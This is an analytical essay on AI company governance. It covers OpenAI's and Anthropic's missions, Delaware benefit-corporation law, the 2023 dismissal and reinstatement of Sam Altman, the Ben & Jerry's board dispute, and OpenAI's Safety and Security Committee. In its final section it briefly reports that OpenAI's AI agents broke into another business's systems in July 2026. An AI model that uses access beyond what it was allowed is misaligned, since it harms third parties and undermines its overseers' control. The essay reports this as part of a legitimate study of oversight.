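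However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI in September to confirm that it stood by the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it. A director who wanted to invoke the promise could cite the Charter, and Altman could cite his more recent principles in response.

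Anthropic's purpose leaves less room for this argument. Willison found that in the 2021 version of its certificate, the company committed to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Developing AI is part of the purpose in both, whereas OpenAI could in principle fulfil its mission by helping someone else. An Anthropic director who concluded that the company should stop building new models would have to rely almost entirely on the word "responsibly".

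Anthropic's founders also believe that the company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales, according to its lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives Anthropic's reasoning, which is that useful safety research requires frontier models, commercial success helps pay for them, and a company has to be viable if it wants competitors to copy its good practices.

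Each step is plausible. Together they make the company's survival a means to the mission, but such an important one that it is hard to imagine the founders ever giving it up. A director could accept all the reasoning and still think that at some point the company should risk its own future to prevent a disaster. One of OpenAI's directors took this view in November 2023, telling managers that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

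OpenAI's account of how money relates to its mission has shifted. In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions for shareholders' benefit. OpenAI now describes a structure in which the mission and commercial success "advance together". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented the restructuring as the latest step in almost ten years of changes that furthered the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that commercial goals, once a means of paying for the mission, have become an end in themselves. Both sides could cite the same billions of dollars of investment as evidence.

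### When both sides are sincere

Suppose a company can release a new model now or spend six months on further tests. The founder and an independent director agree that releasing it now carries a 1% risk of disaster, and that the tests would remove this risk. If they wait, however, a careless rival might take the lead, and they agree that this would carry a 3% risk of disaster. If q is the chance that the rival takes the lead during the delay, the risk from waiting is

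q × 3%

The founder puts q at 0.5, which makes the risk of waiting 1.5%, so he votes to release the model. The director puts q at 0.2, which makes that risk 0.6%, so she votes to delay. Either would change their vote if their estimate of q crossed one third, where waiting and releasing both carry a 1% risk.

The founder and the director count the same people, care about the same harms and ignore the profits. They disagree only about what a competitor will do, which neither can check before the vote. They may not learn much afterwards either. If the company releases the model, nobody will find out what the rival would have done during a delay. If it waits and the rival takes the lead, the founder will feel vindicated, but the director had also given this a 20% chance. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the founder's estimate of 50% a 71% chance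 of being the right one (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2)).

The founder's calculation also assumes that releasing the model keeps the rival from taking the lead. If the rival would still have a 20% chance of overtaking the company after a release, perhaps because the release makes it hurry, then releasing carries a total risk of about 1.6%, and even the founder should wait. The founder and the director could easily agree on every other number without noticing that they disagree about the rival's chance of overtaking the company after a release.

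Financial independence helps a little, because the director has no large shareholding that could tempt her to believe a rival is close behind. But if she has never worked at an AI laboratory, her estimate of 0.2 may be little more than a guess.

### Why founders' readings tend to prevail

Founders usually wrote the mission, so they can claim to know what they meant. They can also reinterpret it as circumstances change. OpenAI's 2026 principles name only Altman as author, and in them he promises that the company will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

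Founders who run the company also control much of what directors learn. In the example, nearly everything the director knows about the rival and the safety tests would come from people who report to the founder. According to an account that Fried and Reiter cite, OpenAI's board learned about the release of ChatGPT only after it happened.

Employees' loyalty also matters, since researchers who share the founder's view of the mission may leave if a director insists on her own. A board that loses such a dispute may not get another chance. Fried and Reiter presume that the directors who joined OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis got their seats partly because the people choosing them expected them to behave differently from their predecessors.

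None of this makes the founders right, and they don't always agree with one another. The FLAW's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts how Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI with Altman, Brockman and others, sued the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit commitment. A federal jury in Oakland rejected his case in May 2026. *How Mission-Driven Corporations Are Reshaping Corporate Governance* (Escobar, 2026) reports that the jury did so on procedural grounds, so the verdict did not settle which founder had understood the mission correctly.

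The founders have a serious argument that the directors may be the ones who misread the mission. A director who approves a model that causes a disaster will be notorious, but if she blocks a model that would have helped cure a disease, the patients will never hear of her. This gives her a reason to be too cautious even if she has no financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit people, and a director who thinks only about preventing disasters neglects those benefits. In the example, if the founder's estimate of q is correct, the director's delay, which she intended to reduce the risk of disaster, raises it from 1% to 1.5%.

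This is the kind of mistake Fried and Reiter have in mind when they worry that mission guardians will do too much. But the risk of such mistakes is a weak argument for letting founders decide, because a founder's interpretation can be just as mistaken, and the founder usually has a large financial interest in it.

### Why judges rarely settle the matter

A court could in theory decide whose reading is correct, but Delaware's legislature has left most of the choice to directors. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit. It contains no formula for doing so, and Fried and Reiter report that Delaware's courts have not provided one either. In their example, directors could give the three equal weight, with profit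 at 33% and the other two at a combined 67%, or they could give profit 20% and each of the others 40%.

The weight a board gives each interest can decide its vote. Suppose it scores a release at +10 for shareholders, −2 for the people it affects and −4 for the mission. With equal weights the average is about +1.3 and the board approves the release, but with weights of 20%, 40% and 40% the average is −0.4 and it refuses. Real boards don't add up scores like this, but a judge would probably accept either decision. Fried and Reiter chose weights that show how little investors can insist on. Directors can also favour investors, and Dorff and Whitmer warned that a PBC's board may choose profit over purpose even if a charity appointed its members.

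A shareholder who sues over how directors balanced the company's goals faces a standard that is very generous to the directors. They satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The founder and the director in the release example would both easily meet this standard. Under Section 365, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances these goals. Delaware law therefore does not require the financial independence that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise.

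Even a shareholder who wins may get no money from the directors. Delaware lets a company waive directors' liability for damages when they were careless, but not when they were disloyal or acted in bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three goals properly is normally not considered disloyal or in bad faith, so the waiver can cover her. Fried and Reiter found such a waiver in OpenAI Group's charter and expect it to discourage lawsuits. A judge might still order the board to act differently, but the shareholder would have to pay for a difficult case with little prospect of damages.

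Section 367 limits suits over the mission to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. At OpenAI Group's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that was a $10 billion stake. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, this comes to about 24,100 shares. A listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over the mission, but many of them would be more likely to complain that the board had given up too much profit.

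The people the mission is meant to help have no such right. Under section 365(b), directors do not owe a duty to someone merely because that person would gain from the company's public benefit. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted that benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and measures.

OpenAI is a partial exception because a charity controls it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". These beneficiaries have not collectively stated what level of risk they prefer, so she would face the same problems of interpretation as the directors.

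### OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to remove balancing from one kind of decision. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under the California Department of Justice's agreement, this rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides. The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can delay or halt a model's release. The company's charter also protects directors from liability for following the rule.

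This is a much stricter legal standard than section 365. In the scoring example, the +10 for shareholders no longer counts, and the board must refuse the release because it scores −4 for the mission. A director can't use expected profits to defend a dangerous product.

But the rule would not help the founder and the director who disagreed about the careless rival, since both were already considering only the mission. A founder might also defend making money as a way to serve the mission, by saying that without the revenue from a release, OpenAI will fall behind a less careful company and lose its influence over how AGI develops. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources to fulfil its mission. A director would then have to decide whether the founder was making an honest prediction or using the mission as an excuse to make money, when the founder could make the same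 argument in either case.

People can also disagree about which decisions the rule covers. Fried and Reiter expect safety and security issues to arise in many AI projects, which could leave directors free, or even obliged, to ignore profit much of the time. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI campaigned against a safety law, for example, its directors might call this a safety issue or ordinary business. Not For Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it understood "safety and security", and that the contract giving the SSC its approval rights was not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions fall under the mission-only rule and which allow balancing, or whether the directors are following the rule.

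### A law built for companies moving the other way

The PBC began as a way to protect businesses that wanted to do good. According to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, a common account traces it to B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies socially responsible companies and wanted something more permanent than its certification. A board that gave up a lot of profit for the public good could then cite the law to angry shareholders.

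In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), a paper featured on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI has reversed the intended use of this protection. The law's drafters had in mind companies that start from profit and move towards a public purpose, and they meant to protect directors who depart from profit. Because OpenAI started with a public purpose and then moved towards profit, the law now protects its directors when they depart from the mission.

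The change is easiest to see in a decision unrelated to safety. Suppose OpenAI must choose between offering a cheap version of a medical model in poor countries and earning more by selling only an expensive version in rich ones. Dorff and Whitmer explain that before October 2025, OpenAI's governing documents put the charitable mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A director who chose the expensive version purely for the money would have violated that priority. Now she can say she balanced the mission against shareholders' interests, and section 365 protects her.

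Goldblatt also argues that the waiver of damages protects the decisions that a company with a mission most needs to police. Goldblatt adds that because the mission is so broad and profit is now a legitimate goal, there is no benchmark for judging whether directors have balanced the two properly.

His argument is strongest for decisions about prices, lobbying and who gets access to the technology. It is weaker on safety, where OpenAI's directors are not allowed to balance competing interests. They also have duties to the mission when they act for the Foundation, although most of them sit on both boards and may not always know which role they are in. Anthropic, by contrast, has been a PBC since at least 2021 and never had a charity's duty to put its mission first. It used the law roughly as the drafters intended, to let a business give up some profit to benefit the public.

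Goldblatt thinks even a stricter law would not address steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check. A company might shorten its safety tests by a few days for each new model, always for a sensible reason, until tests that once took three months took two weeks. The founder could sincerely describe each change as necessary for the mission, and the directors might never vote on whether two weeks was enough.

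## What happened when independent directors defied the people running or owning the company?

Directors charged with protecting a company's mission have openly defied its managers or owners twice, and they lost both times. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him five days later. In July 2021, the directors of Ben & Jerry's moved to stop sales of its ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, but Unilever, the company's owner, arranged for those sales to continue indefinitely. In both cases, investors had not chosen the directors and could not easily remove them, so a lack of independence from investors does not explain the failures.

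### The six directors of OpenAI

Before the dismissal, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and RAND researcher; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The board had full control of the for-profit company, and Fried and Reiter found no sign that it had any obligation except to pursue the mission. OpenAI had warned every investor in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

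The three outside directors could not own shares, but Sutskever could. He testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman for not mentioning an indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

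OpenAI's independent directors had only half the board's votes, so they needed an insider to help them dismiss Altman, and Sutskever joined them. One of the four directors who risked the company's survival had a fortune invested in it, which counts against the view that shareholdings are the main thing stopping boards from taking such risks.

### Five days in November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman soon resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, got a few minutes' notice.

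Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their legal duties and told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

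The remaining directors considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that they met Anthropic about it, though he was "not excited" about the idea. The plan resembled the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment, except that nobody had shown that Anthropic was close to building AGI.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. The four directors wrote to employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new research team. The American Bazaar reported from the trial that, within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them.

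On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that Sutskever "deeply regrets" his role. By Wednesday the board had given in, and Altman became chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors who stayed on the board, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

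### What the directors knew about Altman

The board never gave the public much more than its one sentence about candour. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and that OpenAI had looked like "amateur city" to him. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that a powerful company was at the mercy of four people who explained themselves only in the vaguest terms.

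Testimony at the 2026 OpenAI trial detailed the board's reasons for distrusting Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", which he compiled into a 52-page document at the board's request. He had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley listed the board's "buckets of concerns" as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers, The Mendocino Voice reported. She said the nonprofit structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

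Altman also had a dispute with Toner, who had co-written a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. OODA Loop, citing Bloomberg, says he tried to have her removed from the board. At the trial, Altman said he did not agree that he had lied to or misled the four former colleagues who accused him of it. The jury's verdict was procedural and did not settle who was telling the truth.

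It is still unclear how much the dismissal was about safety. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures.

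These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it can't check whether a model is safe. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, made a similar point. Molo contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that the model didn't need one. Schizer said that if this was true, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model later turned out to be safe.

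### Evidence, staff, preparation and judgment

The directors had evidence but showed almost none of it to the people whose support they needed. Employees had a weekend to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that most of them had probably never met, which had given them a single sentence of explanation. The evidence may also have been weaker than its length suggests, because the board was relying heavily on one executive's account. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that much of the material had come from Murati.

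The board had almost no support among the staff. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Many employees also owned shares that would lose their value if the company collapsed. Even Murati, who had complained about Altman and briefly held his job, signed the letter demanding his return. The directors may have assumed that executives who criticised Altman in private would support the board in public.

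In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson (2024) compared the employees' action to "informal unionization without the actual union" and thought it might encourage workers elsewhere to defy unpopular boards. They also warned that a board almost always loses credibility when it reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure. OpenAI's directors reversed themselves in this way, since they reinstated Altman without announcing that they had been wrong about him.

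The board's lack of preparation is harder to excuse. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Yet he testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff. He said in his deposition that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Microsoft learned of the removal only on Friday but had a new subsidiary ready by Saturday.

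The directors had reason to keep their plan secret, because Altman might have fought back if he had known about it. But they could still have secretly written a fuller explanation, found a permanent successor and worked out what to do if the staff threatened to leave. Doing so required experience of running a contested dismissal rather than more independence from investors, and people don't necessarily get that experience by studying AI policy.

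Whether the directors also misread the mission depends on whether destroying OpenAI would have slowed dangerous work or put it in safer hands. The director who answered Kwon had a reasonable position in principle. A charity that exists to make AGI safe should be willing to close a business that makes it dangerous, and OpenAI had warned its investors that they might lose everything. But after Microsoft's offer, destroying OpenAI would probably have led several hundred of the same researchers to do the same work for an ordinary company with no charity in control. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded.

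So by Monday even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to bring Altman back. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sutskever told the jury, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." Someone who believed that could vote to remove Altman on Friday and ask for his return on Monday without contradiction, because by then keeping him out meant losing almost everybody else. The directors' biggest mistake was probably overestimating their power, since they could decide who ran OpenAI but not where its researchers worked.

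### The board that Unilever agreed to at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's directors had much less legal power than OpenAI's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream company in 1978 and ran it both to make money and to support progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought it in 2000 and, to secure the deal, accepted a board it would not control.

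Unilever filled two of the eleven board seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only by a majority vote among themselves. They were primarily responsible for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and chose the chief executive, to whom all employees ultimately reported.

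For two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing. Ben & Jerry's released flavours supporting Barack Obama's presidency, action on climate change and Black Lives Matter. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after the directors objected that closing it would violate the social mission. If that account is right, the directors won a concession that cost Unilever money without outsiders noticing.

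### The 2021 decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and in territory it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, had no need to please Unilever's investors, but she had strong commitments of her own. She ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and received support from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee.

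On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied territory was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted this promise and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position. The promise was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so it would be hard for Zinger to sell in Tel Aviv but not in the settlements.

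More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six, including New York, Florida and Texas, told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, as did a group of Unilever's shareholders, and customers brought two class actions in Israel.

In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract had been about to expire. The settlement gave him ownership of the business, including the rights to the Hebrew brand name, and let him sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's directors sued Unilever the next month but could not undo the transfer.

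The directors won some concessions in a confidential settlement that December. Unilever promised to buy ingredients from a Palestinian almond collective, and a later amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever also agreed to pay $5 million in total to human rights organisations chosen by Mittal, subject to its consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever then rejected her first two choices because they supported a boycott of Israel, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that the rejection was reasonable.

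The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking the donations, failing to pay the almond farmers and stopping four attempts to speak about Israel on social media. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying the trustees resisted basic oversight.

Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum promptly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including past service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. By January 2026 only the parent company's two appointees were left. The departed directors asked the court for permission to challenge these changes as part of the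 2024 lawsuit, which was still pending when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May.

### Fried and Reiter's "double trouble"

Fried and Reiter treat the two cases as evidence that guardians, who are agents without principals, can do too much as well as too little. They call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they believe the mission requires.

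Fried and Reiter say this happened at both companies. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, several lawsuits and eventually its chief executive, while Zinger's position improved. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors to remove a chief executive they did not trust. He kept his job, most of the directors lost theirs, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors.

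The harm to investors is less certain than the reversal of the directors' aims. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in value within days of the Ben & Jerry's announcement, but it had also just reported disappointing results and warned about rising costs. Its chief executive announced his retirement more than a year later, after a failed acquisition attempt and after an activist investor had joined the board. OpenAI's investors had a very bad week, but the company's $80 billion valuation three months later suggests that they suffered little lasting damage.

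There is better evidence that OpenAI became less focused on safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at the company, testified that the new directors did not have the same safety experience as those they replaced. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. But Campbell had also seen the company shift from research towards products over several years, so some of this might have happened even if the board had done nothing.

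### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

OpenAI investors might be reassured that other companies with boards or trusts that choose their own members have stayed profitable for a long time. A charitable trust whose trustees pick their own successors has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and can choose all its directors. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, a foundation appoints most of the board.

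The Hershey trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation both need the companies they control to make money. The Hershey trust supports a school with the company's earnings, and its trustees would violate their duty if they let directors give up profit for some other cause. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put shareholders first. Novo Nordisk's foundation has to provide a stable basis for the company's business, support medical research and hospital work on diabetes, and give to scientific and humanitarian causes. It provides that stability largely by keeping control of the company, and it needs a steady income for the rest. When Novo Nordisk sells more medicine, both its shareholders and the foundation's beneficiaries gain.

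OpenAI's mission may require the company to abandon a profitable product, and extra income for its charity would not make a dangerous model safe. By contrast, the directors of most of the Danish foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied seldom had to choose between their mission and the company's profits.

The comparison also suggests that self-appointment alone does not cause the problem Fried and Reiter describe, because Hershey's trustees choose their successors just as OpenAI's directors do. OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's are unusual because their missions can hurt investors and their owners, staff or business partners are able to resist when that happens.

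### How much two failures can prove

Two defeats are weak evidence, because even if boards like these won half of their open confrontations, they would lose two out of two a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two examples of guardians whom investors could not remove, and say that such arrangements might work indefinitely elsewhere. At Anthropic, by contrast, a large enough majority of investors can remove the trustees. Counting only public confrontations also leaves out private successes. Ben & Jerry's had two decades of compromise before 2021, and researchers will rarely hear about it if a guardian quietly persuades managers to drop a bad idea.

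Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes. He did not identify the dispute or the side that hired him. This is a reason to check the paper's more contestable judgments, but not to reject the paper, which cites court filings from both sides of the Ben & Jerry's dispute.

Fried and Reiter say that the Israel decision fell outside the company's mission, which they say historically focused exclusively on matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk. But the mission statement they quote in a footnote also commits the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", although it supports their reading by calling the mission "nonpartisan". The directors and Unilever could sincerely have disagreed about whether the mission covered the occupied territory.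 Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, in which case they did not entirely fail.

A failed intervention can also come from too little power and not from bad judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board is considering whether to dismiss a chief executive. If the dismissal lasts, it will reduce the risk of a disaster by 3 percentage points. If the staff force the board to reverse it, the risk will rise by 1 point because careful people will leave. If p is the chance of success, the board should try when

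p × 3 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true whenever p is above 25%. A sensible board with a 40% chance of success would go ahead, even though it would fail more often than not. To show that OpenAI's directors judged badly, a critic would need evidence beyond the outcome that they should have known their chances were very low, or that Altman was a better leader for the mission than they thought. Their poor preparation is the stronger criticism, because it lowered p and was within their control.

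Fried's claim is narrower than the word "fiasco" in his paper might suggest. He told Gioino (2026), an editor at Fortune, that he was not saying OpenAI's directors were bad people or "did the wrong thing", only that in retrospect they had endangered investors and achieved the opposite of their aim. He proposes giving investors a way to remove guardians, which would make reckless interventions less likely but would also weaken guardians who were right. Both boards lost even without such a rule. Unilever and Magnum got around directors they supposedly could not remove by selling a business and later by rewriting the bylaws, although the former directors dispute that this was legal.

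### What Toner and McCauley concluded

Toner and McCauley defended the decision to dismiss Altman in an essay for The Economist in May 2024, citing senior managers who had accused him of creating "a toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account of events.

Former OpenAI directors McCauley and Toner changed their minds about whether a company like OpenAI can govern itself. McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018 she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. By 2024 she and Toner believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, according to Jobs & Hire's *Ex-OpenAI Board Members Casting Doubt on Altman’s Leadership*, and they called for governments to regulate AI companies. They had an interest in blaming the structure rather than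 their own handling of Altman's dismissal, but few people have had a better view of how the structure worked.

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians answer to nobody, while Toner and McCauley found that a board with complete legal control could not make its decision last a week. Both problems can exist at once, because a board that answers to no one also has no one obliged to support it. OpenAI's directors had no regulator or independent investigator who could examine Sutskever's 52 pages and tell the staff whether the accusations were true. In a talk that year, Toner proposed that outside auditors examine AI companies' work so that they "aren't just grading their own homework". She and McCauley also warned that badly written laws could burden small companies and protect the largest from competition, and they wanted the people writing the rules to be independent of those companies too.

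## What have OpenAI's independent directors done since the 2025 restructuring?

Since the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's directors have used their power more quietly than the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has twice formally asked the company to delay models, according to its chair, who said he met no resistance. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and six of those nine have business interests in OpenAI or its market. OpenAI has not explained what the committee knew before the company's AI agents broke into another business's systems in July 2026.

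### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice, only the Foundation's board can decide to give these shares up. The company's shareholders can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

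Such a vote would be hard to win. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two thirds, which they can't do without Microsoft's 27%. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval for a few large decisions, such as changing its mission, selling major assets or creating new shares that can vote for directors. On most other business, including prices and lobbying, the Foundation influences the company mainly by choosing its directors.

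Safety is the exception. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. Before managers release a model, the committee can ask for more test results, demand extra safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets all of the company's own risk thresholds. It must consider only the mission when it decides. If managers released a model that the committee had halted, the company would break its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation's board could then replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the managers. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on whether to remove themselves from it.

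Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is an observer on the company's board. This gives him a right to see whatever managers regularly give the company's directors, and any other safety information managers share with those directors. If managers withhold something from the company's board too, he has to know enough to ask for it.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI made 20 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return did not object to the restructuring. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. The main commitments about directors were these:

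| Commitment | What the public knows, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most of the company's directors are independent, as judged by the company's own board | Only Altman works for the company, but five others have commercial ties |
| The SSC has a contractual right to approve safety decisions | The contract is not public |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, for free | No sign of staff who help with oversight |
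| Committees made up only of independent directors handle audit, pay and nominations | No public confirmation of who sits on them |
| Within a year, a second Foundation director has no seat on the company's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No sign of a first report |

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed all 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. The group judged that OpenAI had kept five, and presumed it had kept eight more because nothing suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant": that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, that the Foundation receive resources, and that a majority of directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

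These reviewers opposed the restructuring and had strong reason to look for violations, so their failure to identify a definite one counts in OpenAI's favour. But there is little basis for presuming compliance when the relevant contracts, policies and meetings are private.

### The models the committee delayed

The best evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had "formally requested" delays twice. He also said it had asked "many other times" for more information before its final review of a model, which also caused delays. He said managers had not pushed back.

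This is an improvement on 2023, though the committee has an easier task than the old board. It can delay a model without having to accuse anyone of lying or find a new chief executive, and employees have little reason to threaten to resign over a few weeks' delay. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. The delays are some evidence against that description.

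It is hard to judge how much the delays matter because OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used its powers. Kolter's description could fit a two-day delay over a missing test result or a two-month delay over a biological-weapons risk. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because it never asked for anything they strongly opposed. Kolter was under oath, but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so he had some reason to present its oversight in a good light.

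### A committee with no known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time employees in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and their jobs were in grantmaking and general operations. As of September, the Foundation still had no chief executive.

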